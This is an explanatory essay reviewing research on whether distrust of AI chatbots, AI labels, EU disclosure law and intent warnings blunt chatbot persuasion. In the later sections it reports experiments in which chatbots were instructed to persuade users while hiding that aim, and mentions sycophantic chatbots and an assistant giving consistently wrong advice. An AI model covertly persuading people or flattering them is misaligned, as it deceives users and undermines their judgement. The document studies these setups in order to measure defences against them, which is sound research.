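# Why distrust of AI chatbots often fails to filter what they say

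## What is epistemic vigilance, and what would it mean for it to fail?

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental checks people apply to what others tell them before accepting it. Some checks concern the speaker, above all whether the speaker knows the subject and means well. Others test whether the message fits what the listener already believes and whether the reasons given for it are sound. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and six colleagues set out the idea in 2010 with human speakers in mind. Researchers now apply it to AI chatbots, because people who say they distrust these systems often believe what a chatbot has told them.

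Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) includes one such conversation. An American volunteer believed that aliens had turned up at a Miami shopping mall, reasoning that every police officer in the city would not otherwise have responded to a fight among teenagers. The volunteer rated the belief 78 on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, answered that police often send large numbers to crowded places, that video is easy to fake or misread, and that a real visit would have drawn scientific attention. The volunteer objected that the place had been strangely lit up and that nobody was arrested. After a second, similar reply, the volunteer conceded, "Perhaps it was truly just an overblown altercation," and the rating fell to 12.

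The transcript doesn't include a measure of how much this volunteer trusted AI. But David Rand, one of the psychologists who ran the experiment, told Nieman Lab that the method "still works even for people who strongly distrust AI", and later data support this. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) pooled three experiments with 2,594 participants, who had all rated their trust in AI beforehand. Among people whose trust was well below average (by one standard deviation, a common unit of spread), discussing their conspiracy theory with the chatbot still lowered belief in it by 10.7 points more than discussing something else with the chatbot.

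The chatbot was almost certainly right about Miami, and a person who changes a false belief after hearing good reasons has done nothing obviously wrong. Whether this counts as a failure of vigilance depends on what vigilance is supposed to do.

### Why communication needs vigilance

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) starts from the observation that other people are mistaken about as often as we are, and know things that we don't. If honest error were the only danger, believing everyone might be a decent policy. The greater danger is that speakers and listeners have different interests. A listener wants true and relevant information, whereas a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener and does best to choose whichever message will produce it, true or false. Unchecked, this could cancel the benefits of listening. Since people still rely on each other's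 word all day long, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners calibrate their trust well enough for communication to be beneficial on average, and that the capacity to communicate evolved together with the capacity to be vigilant. They describe several of their assumptions as rather speculative.

They compare vigilance to the way people walk down a crowded street. People walk among strangers without hesitation while tracking where others are heading and looking out for anyone absent-minded or aggressive. This monitoring is usually too slight to notice, but it increases when something looks wrong. Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust, because it keeps the risk of trusting others low enough to accept. Its opposite is blind trust.

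On a rival view, people believe first and check later. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert tested this by showing participants statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. Participants who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false statements as true, as if acceptance were automatic and only rejection took effort. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants could infer nothing from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so they had no reason to make the effort. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

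Sperber's group argue that understanding a statement requires tentative trust. Suppose Andy thinks Joan is an underpaid junior academic. He objects that champagne is too expensive for her to bring to a party, and Barbara answers, "Joan has money." To understand the reply, Andy has to work out what would follow if he accepted it, which is that Joan can easily afford champagne. He can do that and still conclude that Barbara is wrong. His tentative trust becomes belief only if his vigilance turns up no reason to doubt her. Sperber's group allow that this trust may still leave people somewhat inclined to accept what they are told. On this account, anyone who reads a chatbot's answer closely enough to understand it has already trusted it tentatively, whatever they would say about AI in a survey.

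### Checking the speaker and checking the message

Source vigilance means assessing the speaker. According to Sperber and colleagues, a reliable informant must be competent, meaning they have genuine information, and benevolent, meaning they intend to share it with this audience. Both depend on the occasion. You might trust Joan on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Judging case by case takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions, which they form quickly. In one experiment that the paper reviews, people rated how trustworthy faces looked after seeing them for a tenth of a second, and these ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. Demeanour isn't much help in spotting liars either, and even trained observers struggle to detect them.

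Content vigilance means evaluating a claim itself, regardless of who makes it. The form that takes less effort is coherence checking, which compares a new claim with the beliefs that come to mind while understanding it. For example, you believe Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Medical training takes too long for both to be true, so you have to either revise your belief about Gil or trust Lucy less.

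Argument evaluation, the more deliberate form of vigilance, means judging whether the reasons offered support the conclusion. For example, Andy says Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend, and Barbara replies that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. She gives Andy a premise and lets him draw his own conclusion about the girlfriend, which doesn't require much trust in her judgement.

### Mercier's case that people are too stubborn

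Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, has since renamed the idea "open vigilance". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast, he calls this a rebranding, but the new name also reflects an argument about how the checks evolved. Chimpanzees have little reason to trust one another and ignore even a helpful pointing finger. If their ancestors resembled chimpanzees in this, humans started out closed to information from others, and the checks evolved so that they could safely accept more of it. Mercier says people mostly ignore a claim that clashes with their beliefs unless they hear a good argument for it or trust its source.

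On this view, the usual mistake is to trust too little. When people estimate the length of the Nile and then see the guess of someone equally well informed, they move only about a third of the way towards it, although halfway would be sensible. Mercier argues that people quickly see the harm from misplaced trust (the neighbour never returns the drill), but when they refuse to trust, they don't see the favour they would have received later. Nearly all believers in conspiracy theories have heard the accurate version and rejected it. The volunteer with the Miami aliens likewise seems to have been too distrustful before finally accepting something true.

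Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that this confidence does not carry over to machines. Fluent, assured human speakers lose reputation over time if they are wrong, so their assurance carries some information. Developers train language models to give answers that readers like, which produces the same assured manner without that risk. Kubsch concludes that source vigilance has almost no real evidence to draw on. That seems too strong, since users can weigh the interests of the company behind a chatbot and of whoever wrote its instructions. The paper is also theoretical, and Kubsch acknowledges that vigilance, measured as a disposition, has not been tested in the crucial situation, where an AI is confidently wrong. Still, the paper identifies a real gap in Mercier's case, which rests on how people deal with other people.

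### Trust, reliance and belief change

In most experiments on chatbot persuasion, participants rate a claim from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), talk to the chatbot, and rate the claim again. The difference between the two ratings is the belief change. In the second study that Costello and colleagues report, average belief in the participant's chosen conspiracy theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9, or 14.6 points. Part of that drop could be regression to the mean, because the study kept only people who began at 50 or above, and people selected for high ratings tend to give somewhat lower ones the second time. To account for this, a control group talked to the AI about pets, firefighters or the medical system. Their belief in their own conspiracy theories fell by 1.4 points, so the chatbot's arguments account for about 13 points of the drop. Among people who discussed their conspiracy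 theory with the chatbot and had started above the midpoint, 23% ended below it, so most still leaned towards the conspiracy.

Trust is measured separately and more crudely. Costello and colleagues asked people how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, with the sentence "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT". By the standards of the 2010 theory, this captures only a general impression. Someone may disagree with the sentence because they worry about privacy or jobs, and still think a chatbot is competent to discuss the moon landings. Some people classified as distrustful may therefore never have distrusted the chatbot on the topic being discussed.

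Reliance is what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of research on decisions made with AI advice, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and point out that a person may have little trust in a system and rely on it anyway. Researchers have several ways to count it, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) sets out. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. For numerical estimates there is the weight of advice:

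weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 6,000 kilometres for the Nile, hears 7,500 and settles on 6,500 has given the advice a weight of one third.

People can rely on a source without trusting it much. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more, partly because it was socially easier to approach. A person who has no idea of the answer may also follow an adviser they think poorly of, so it is hard to infer trust from reliance. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 two-option reasoning questions, discuss five of them with an assistant, and then answer those five again. When nobody told participants which answers were correct, an assistant that had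 always given wrong advice still persuaded them 48% of the time. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figure was 21%. But in the first two of the four experiments, the final question was one on which the participant had felt least sure, so some of those who switched may have had little faith in the assistant. People can follow advice in this way without believing it, and can also shift a belief by ten points without acting on it.

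### Filters and discounts

None of these measures shows whether people believe the right things. For that, researchers use discernment, which means accepting true claims more than false ones. The usual score is the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false claims. It separates two effects that distrust might have. A filter stops false claims and lets true ones pass, while a discount lowers belief in everything. Some invented ratings on the 0–100 scale make the difference plain:

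| | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distrust | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Distrust as a discount | 55 | 35 | 20 |
| Distrust as a filter | 70 | 35 | 35 |

A study that tested only false claims would record the same 15-point success in both lower rows. Kubsch explains the distinction using signal detection theory, a statistical account of how signals are told from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person tells sound claims from unsound ones, and the criterion is how much suspicion they apply overall. A discount changes the criterion but not sensitivity.

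The gap can shrink even when a person still ranks every claim in the same order, so it helps to look at rankings as well. If distrust cut every rating in half, for example, the figures in the top row would become 35 and 25 and the gap would shrink to 10, but the ranking would not change. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) tested a briefing on the strategies behind misinformation. With the full briefing, the chance that a participant ranked a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80%, and belief in false claims fell by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale without a matching fall for true claims. These results are consistent with filtering, but the effect was small, and the change in the average gap was not statistically significant.

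Teaching people to be careful often makes them suspicious of authentic material too. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) notes that earlier efforts against misinformation had this effect, and reports that short tips about specific visual flaws avoided it. Correcting people's beliefs also doesn't necessarily improve their judgement. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), conversations with a chatbot made people believe less misinformation but left them with no lasting skill at spotting it.

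"Vigilance failed" can mean that distrust did not reduce belief change or that it did not improve discernment, and either can happen without the other. The conspiracy experiments show a partial failure on belief change. Each step down the seven-point trust scale made the chatbot's effect about 2.1 points smaller, so distrust weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. The experiments show very little about discernment, because the chatbot was usually arguing for the truth. When Costello and colleagues had a web-searching AI model check the participants' theories, it labelled just over 70% of them false or mostly false, and about one in ten plausible or mostly true. With such theories, distrust mainly helped people hold on to mistaken beliefs. To find out whether distrust works as a filter, an experimenter has to have the chatbot argue for true claims with some participants and false claims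 with others, then compare how far the distrustful participants moved in each case.

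## Does knowing that the speaker is an AI change what people believe?

People tend to rate advice lower when they think an AI gave it, but their ratings are only loosely related to how they use the advice. A possible explanation comes from the eight computer science graduate students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, who trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more. Each spent over an hour comparing human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. They knew that AI makes things up and thought its reasoning was shallow. They thought more highly of teaching assistants, who know where students struggle, but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. One student used AI "way more than I probably should" because nobody would judge them. Another called it "terrible at math" but had nobody else to ask at two in the morning.

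For these eight students, trust meant thinking the answer was likely to be right, but their reliance also depended on how hard it would be to ask someone else. Telling them that AI makes mistakes would probably have changed very little, since they already believed it. Eight people describing their own habits can't show how common this pattern is.

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, measured people's lower opinion of AI on a much larger scale. In July 2025 they showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional person asks for health advice: whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether to freeze eggs to preserve fertility. Participants read that the advice came from a licensed nurse, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT. The results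 include only participants who could then name the source. The first two columns below combine the cholesterol and chest-pain conversations.

| Stated source | Credibility of the advice (1–5) | Should the patient take it? (1–4) | Competence of the source (1–7) | Benevolence of the source (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 | 5.39 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 | 4.76 |
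| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 | 4.81 |

Participants rated the human nurse higher than the AI on every measure, but the gap was smaller when they decided whether to recommend the advice. The source accounted for about 3% of the variation in credibility ratings and only 1% of the variation in whether the patient should take the advice. Whether the advice sounded right had a larger effect on recommendations. About half the participants read advice that was accurate but went against common sense, such as eating full-fat dairy while cutting carbohydrates. Whether the advice fit common sense accounted for about 5% of the variation in recommendations.

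This experiment shows that people rate AI lower as a source, an attitude that source vigilance would depend on. It doesn't show whether that attitude protects their beliefs, because no participant rated a belief before and after hearing the advice or had to act on the advice.

### How much of the effect survives distrust

The conspiracy experiments that Costello and colleagues pooled did measure belief, so they allow a rough estimate of how much distrust protected people. For each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale, the chatbot's effect was 2.13 points larger. One standard deviation on such a scale is usually between one and two points. If that holds here, the effect on distrustful participants, those one standard deviation below average trust, was roughly two to four points smaller than on someone of average trust, and the 10.7 points they still moved was between 70%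 and 85% of the average person's change.

This is less certain for people who detest AI. Someone who strongly agrees that they trust the technology is six steps up the scale from someone who strongly disagrees. At 2.13 points per step, the difference between them is nearly 13 points, about as large as the chatbot's average effect in the newest of the three experiments. This calculation assumes that the relationship is linear across the full scale, which may not be true, but it is a reason to treat the result as applying to ordinary sceptics.

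The 2.13 figure also may not be the effect of trust itself, because the researchers measured how much people trusted AI but didn't change it. People who distrust AI may be harder to persuade for other reasons, such as a general suspicion of experts, in which case the figure is too high. But a single survey question is a noisy measure of trust, and such noise usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is. To separate the effect of trust from other differences between people, an experimenter has to keep the message the same and change who people think is speaking.

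### The same words under different labels

Researchers were comparing AI and human speakers before chatbots could argue well. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human speakers were equally effective at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing people's stated intentions. In the same year, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues reported that ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five influenced people's moral judgements, even when they knew the advice came from a chatbot.

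*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test, run in 2024 with 1,601 Americans. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it, and rated their support again. Few people have strong feelings about the policies used, which were geoengineering research, drug imports, paying college athletes, and making social media platforms liable for content. An AI wrote all the messages, but the researchers randomly told participants that the author was an "expert AI model" trained in US policy, that it was a human policy expert, or nothing about the author.

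The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the identity label made no detectable difference. Messages with the AI label raised support by 0.11 points more than messages with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even a 1.73-point reduction would have removed less than a fifth of the messages' average effect. Messages with the AI label did about one point worse than those with the human label, a difference that could also be due to chance. Participants' ratings of the messages' accuracy and their willingness to share them didn't differ by label either.

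Participants noticed the labels, since 92% of those who saw one believed it. When the researchers excluded those who didn't believe it, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.8 points and came close to statistical significance. Older participants reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, by an estimated three points. The AI label may well therefore weaken a message's effect slightly, particularly among older people, but not enough to cancel it.

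However, the wording of the label limits what the experiment can show about distrust. Describing the author as an *expert* AI gave readers a reason to think it competent while revealing that it was a machine. All three versions also described the text as "information", without mentioning that the researchers had chosen it to persuade, which is what a vigilant reader would most want to know. The comparison with unlabelled text also has a weakness, because 31% of the people who saw no label had already guessed that an AI wrote the message and would have learned nothing new from the label.

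Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in conversation in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Each of the 955 participants named a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject, such as a pseudoscientific one. OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds. Some participants expected to talk to an AI and others to an "expert", and for some the researchers had the model write in a more human style. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in the other claims by about 5. Neither the description of the speaker nor the writing style made a significant difference.

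The deception only partly worked. The researchers never said that the expert was human. When they asked for comments at the end, 45% of the people in that group clearly described a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result, although sorting people by what they thought afterwards is always slightly less reliable than comparing randomly assigned groups.

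Still, if people were filtering by source, one would expect an expert to have an advantage over a chatbot, and the researchers detected none. They conclude that people were persuaded by the facts. Boissin was more cautious in an interview for Dolan (2025), *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, on the psychology news site PsyPost, saying that the null result "does not mean that source effects never matter".

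### Where the label makes a difference

Less than a year later, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found one in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They recruited people in the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. The 554 people in the final sample each believed a conspiracy theory. One group discussed theirs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, knowing it was an AI. A second group had the same kind of conversation with the same model but thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. A control group chatted with the AI about the fire service.

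The researchers had expected the AI label to make the chatbot more persuasive, on the theory that people lose less face when a machine corrects them, but it made the chatbot less persuasive. Belief fell by about 7 points in the AI group and about 13 in the group that thought it was talking to a human, and barely changed in the control group. So people discounted the AI's arguments by nearly half. They also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. The difference in perceived neutrality statistically accounted for much of the difference in persuasion, but participants gave these ratings after the conversation and may have thought the AI biased because it had just argued with them.

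This is the best evidence so far that an identity label can weaken a chatbot's influence, but it should be treated with care. The researchers tried to make the human believable by adding typing delays and spelling mistakes and running the study only during office hours. Even so, they excluded 87 people, about a third of those given the human label, because they doubted that they were talking to a human. Those who remained may have been unusually easy to convince. But this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If all 87 had stayed in and none had changed their belief, the average fall under the human label would have been about 9 points, still more than the 7 under the AI label.

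The other difficulty is that a second copy of the model had rewritten the text for both groups to sound human, which made it blunter and less polite. This may have seemed natural from a supposed trainee social worker but rude or strange from an AI. Ballot and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because Boissin and colleagues had varied the style and found that it didn't change the label's effect.

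It is still unclear why the two studies disagree. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of machines when their own health is involved, and that attitudes to chatbots had become more negative by the time they collected their data. Other research gives the first explanation some support. The experiment by Landrum and colleagues was also about health, and the AI sources lost credibility. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang in which labelling corrections of health misinformation "AI-written" made them less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss. Nobody has yet tested the explanation directly by running the same experiment on health and non-health topics at the same time.

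Labels also work better on pictures than on text. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labeling a post with an AI-generated image reduced people's belief in the post's main claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The contrast with text makes sense. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood because a camera was there, and anyone who learns that an AI made the picture loses that evidence. But learning that an AI wrote an argument for paying college athletes doesn't change the reasons the argument gives.

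### When a label helps the wrong claims

Like the conspiracy experiments, the other studies so far can't show whether an AI label helps people reject false claims in particular, because their material was mostly sound. The nurse's advice was accurate even when it sounded odd, and Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in their messages by hand.

Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, tested an AI label on both true and false claims with 433 people in China in the spring of 2024. They had GPT-4 write short posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X, based on articles from an official website that debunks rumours. Four posts gave correct information about food safety or preventing disease, and four repeated the rumours. Every participant read all eight and rated each one's reliability from 1 to 5. The survey software randomly varied whether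 a red notice appeared at the top, warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

The notice lowered the credibility of the true posts by about 0.2 points and raised that of the false ones. This narrowed the gap between them, making people worse at telling true posts from false ones. Lowering the credibility of both would have harmed people's judgment less.

Telling people that an AI wrote the posts reduced the credibility of true posts more among those with more negative attitudes to AI. It increased the credibility of false posts less among these people, but only on food safety, one of the two topics, and even there the false posts still gained credibility. The notice mainly made these people doubt correct information, even though one would expect them to benefit from it most.

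Lin and Zhang explain the pattern with two stereotypes. People may think of machines as objective, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more believable, and as cold and poor at explaining, which makes a true claim less believable. They add that Chinese media present AI favourably, so the stereotype of machines as objective may be stronger in China.

A simpler explanation is that the notice made people unsure. The study used true posts that had scored above 3.5 for credibility in a pretest and false posts that had scored between 1.5 and 2.5. If a strange red warning makes readers less confident in their first reaction, high ratings would fall towards the middle of the scale and low ones would rise towards it. That would produce the same crossover even if nobody thought machines were objective.

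The study is useful as a warning, but I would not conclude much from it. It covered only eight posts about two topics, and participants rated credibility, which isn't the same as changing their minds.

### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design their chatbots so that people are clearly informed, from the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out what companies must do. The requirement does not apply if this is already obvious to someone reasonably well-informed, observant and careful, but the Commission wants companies to interpret this exception narrowly.

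Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. This duty began on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market in August. Organisations that use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, or an editor has taken control of it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

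Under the exemption for reviewed text, an AI-written message about drug imports, like those Gallegos and colleagues tested, could appear without a label if a knowledgeable editor had reviewed it first.

According to the European Commission, telling people that they are talking to an AI lets them "calibrate their trust in the content". The evidence for this is weak. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested an AI notice with the EU's label in a live chat, and could rule out an effect on persuasion larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The notice may not even change what people think of the chatbot. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), which studied chatbots that tell users what they want to hear, found that a basic AI disclosure made no detectable difference to how much people trusted the chatbot or how objective they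 thought it was.

Calibrating trust means trusting a source more when it is right and less when it is wrong. A notice at the start of every conversation doesn't help people do this, because it is the same whether the answers that follow are good or bad.

A disclosure requirement can still be worth having even if it doesn't make people better judges of a chatbot's answers. The experiment by Ballot and colleagues suggests that, on at least some topics, a chatbot can gain influence by passing itself off as a person, and a law against doing so removes that advantage. People may also want to know whom they are talking to.

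### Why "AI" is a poor clue

Checking a source means judging its competence and benevolence, and the word "AI" covers so many different speakers that it hardly helps with either.

People can't judge how competent a system is from the label "AI" alone. The assistant that always gave wrong advice in the experiments by Jones and colleagues was an AI, and so was the chatbot that used accurate facts to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Even a single system can be reliable on the side effects of a common drug and very unreliable on the opening hours of the local pharmacy. Adding a specialism to the label doesn't seem to help people much. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, participants thought the "AI nurse" no more competent than ChatGPT, even though they had read that its developers trained it on medical data.

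In *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, Yuan, Allott and Kissine have designed an experiment that separates a speaker's identity from its competence. Participants judge whether general-knowledge statements are true or false, then see an AI and a human disagree about each statement and choose which to side with. Some participants learn beforehand that the AI is more accurate, some that the human is, and some learn nothing about accuracy. If people use this information as they should, an accurate AI and an equally accurate human will be equally persuasive. Any difference would come from the label "AI" alone.

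With so little to go on, people rely on their existing views of machines, which vary. Landrum and colleagues asked participants how strongly they agreed that, for example, they understood their own health better than most doctors do. Those who agreed more tended to rate the AI nurse as slightly more competent and the human nurse as slightly less benevolent. For them, an AI label on medical advice is, if anything, a reason to trust it. By contrast, the vaccine sceptics who talked to Claude thought the AI was less neutral than a person. Stereotypes like these may explain why identity labels lower belief in one study, have no effect in another, and raise belief in false claims in a third.

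A chatbot's motive is even harder to judge, because users can't see the instructions that make it argue for one side. Suppose an honest, well-informed speaker would assert a claim 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Hearing the claim from this speaker multiplies the odds that it is true by nine, so a listener who began at 50% should move to 90%. A speaker instructed to promote the claim would assert it whether or not it were true, so hearing it provides no evidence and the listener should stay at 50%.

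Now suppose the listener knows only that the speaker is one of these two, with equal chances. The odds should then be multiplied by

(0.9 + 1) ÷ (0.1 + 1) ≈ 1.7

which takes the listener from 50% to about 63%. That is too little trust if the speaker is honest and too much if it isn't. Learning that the speaker is an AI doesn't improve matters, because either of the two could be a chatbot, just as either could be a person. It would help only if chatbots were more likely than people to be working under such instructions, and the listener knew by how much. Learning what this particular chatbot's instructions were would settle it.

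## Does a warning about the chatbot's purpose work better?

An intent warning tells people that a chatbot may be, or has been, instructed to persuade them. Psychologists had reasons to expect such warnings to work long before chatbots existed. In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, a theory of how consumers deal with advertisers and salespeople. According to the model, people gradually learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, but they use this knowledge only when they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. Once they do, they read more critically and resist more.

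If so, a notice should matter only when it reveals a motive people hadn't noticed. The word "advertisement" might do that above a celebrity's holiday photo but would be redundant on a billboard, and the label "AI" doesn't reveal any motive.

### What earlier research on warnings found

*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined experiments, the earliest from 1961, in which people were warned that they were about to receive a message opposing their own view. Across the 17 experiments that compared warned and unwarned people who received the same message, the warned people agreed with it less, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and this was the direction of the difference in 16 of the 17. But in seven comparisons, people who received both a warning and the message still ended up slightly closer to its position than people who received neither, although the estimate was too uncertain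 to rule out no difference.

Before the message arrived, warnings had the opposite effect. Across 20 experiments, people waiting to hear the other side moved towards it by about 0.4 standard deviations, and further if they expected an expert. When the experimenters cancelled the message, this shift largely disappeared. Wood and Quinn think people were protecting their self-image, since someone who has already moved towards a view looks less gullible when the argument for it comes. This complicates the newer research on chatbots, because someone who has just read that a machine will try to change their mind may be reluctant to admit that it did.

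Once the message arrived, people seem to have resisted mainly by thinking of objections. Warnings generally worked better on topics that affected people directly, which they had more reason to think about. In an experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, a warning reduced agreement by 1.3 standard deviations among people with a personal stake and by less than 0.2 among the rest. This pattern counts against a rival explanation called reactance, in which people resent any threat to their freedom to decide and reject the message without much thought. The resistance disappeared in three experiments that distracted people between the warning and the message, but survived in a fourth that also added a delay.

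People can look for objections to a claim without trying to find out whether it is true. If warnings worked as a filter, they should reduce the influence of weak arguments more than that of strong ones. Wood and Quinn found no sign that the strength of the arguments made a difference, but with so few experiments they could easily have missed an effect.

### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

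The live-chat experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, which found that the EU's AI label had almost no effect on persuasion, also tested a warning about the chatbot's intent. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr ran it with 1,500 British adults in the last week of July 2026. Each participant rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and rated it again. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and instructed it to act as a canvasser who persuades with facts and expert opinion, without revealing that persuasion was its goal.

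About a third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card that carried the EU's "AI generated" badge and said they were about to talk to a chatbot. The rest saw the same card with added text, which said, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", and named the position the chatbot would argue for. The added text also said that the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim, and quoted some of them. Everyone who saw a card had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the main point throughout the chat. The researchers didn't tell the chatbot which notice anyone had seen, so it couldn't adapt.

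Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the identity label, and 6.3 with the intent warning. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, the intent warning reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with no notice (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2). The identity label gave people little new information, because 98–99% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

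Participants who saw the intent warning responded much as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. They were more aware that the chatbot had been trying to influence them, and they reported arguing against it more in their heads. In the chat, 15.5% disagreed openly, using a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice. They were not significantly angrier, which suggests that they were thinking of objections rather than just resenting the attempt.

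Some participants may have been persuaded but not wanted to admit it, which is the self-image problem again. The extra disagreement during the chats suggests this isn't the whole explanation. The warning's effect might also be smaller on other topics, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. But only 79% of those who saw the warning correctly recalled it afterwards, and the researchers estimate that it reduced the shift by about 8.6 points among people who took it in.

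### A warning that fits any chatbot

The card in the British experiment could describe the chatbot's instructions because the researchers had chosen them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that can be given without knowing a chatbot's instructions. The warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

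In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. Researchers measured their views with four attitude questions and a choice between two organisations that could receive a $100 donation. In the second, 1,216 Americans talked to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, on subjects such as the minimum wage and the death penalty. Some saw only the general warning, while others also learned which side the chatbot would take. In both experiments, the chatbot argued against the participant's view. If the participant started near the middle, it argued for a randomly chosen side.

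Across the two experiments, warnings reduced belief change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Naming the chatbot's side in the warning made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, the general warning reduced belief change by 3.2 points and the warning that named the side reduced it by 3.5, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a difference of a few points.

"Roughly half" is a fair summary, but the figure depends on how one averages. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the reduction in points instead of percentages, it was 2.1 points, or about a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift without a warning. The results differ because the chatbots moved people much more on some topics than on others, and the two methods weight those topics differently. These percentages may also understate how well the warnings worked, because some of the shift was probably regression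 to the mean, which no warning could have prevented.

The warnings lowered people's general trust in AI by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could be due to chance. People can evidently become much harder to persuade without thinking worse of AI as a whole. A survey question about trust in AI would therefore not have picked up most of the warnings' effect.

### Why a warning hardly mattered for conspiracy theories

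In the first of Costello and colleagues' two new conspiracy experiments, 132 believers read beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them that their theory was not true. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 among the 333 people who had the standard conversation without this notice. If the notice had worked as well as the political warnings, belief would have fallen by about 5.5 points.

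This could partly be chance. The researchers calculate that their comparisons had a 61% to 75% chance of detecting a halving of the chatbot's effect. Their best estimate is that the chatbot kept 84% of its effect despite the notice, but the plausible range runs from 49% to more than 100%, so a halving is only just compatible with the data. Results from another group make a halving less likely still. The researchers told these 131 people that they would be debating the AI and that each side would try to persuade the other, and their belief fell by 11.9 points. Across both groups, the 263 people who knew the AI's aim moved by about 10.5 points, almost as much as those who hadn't read about it.

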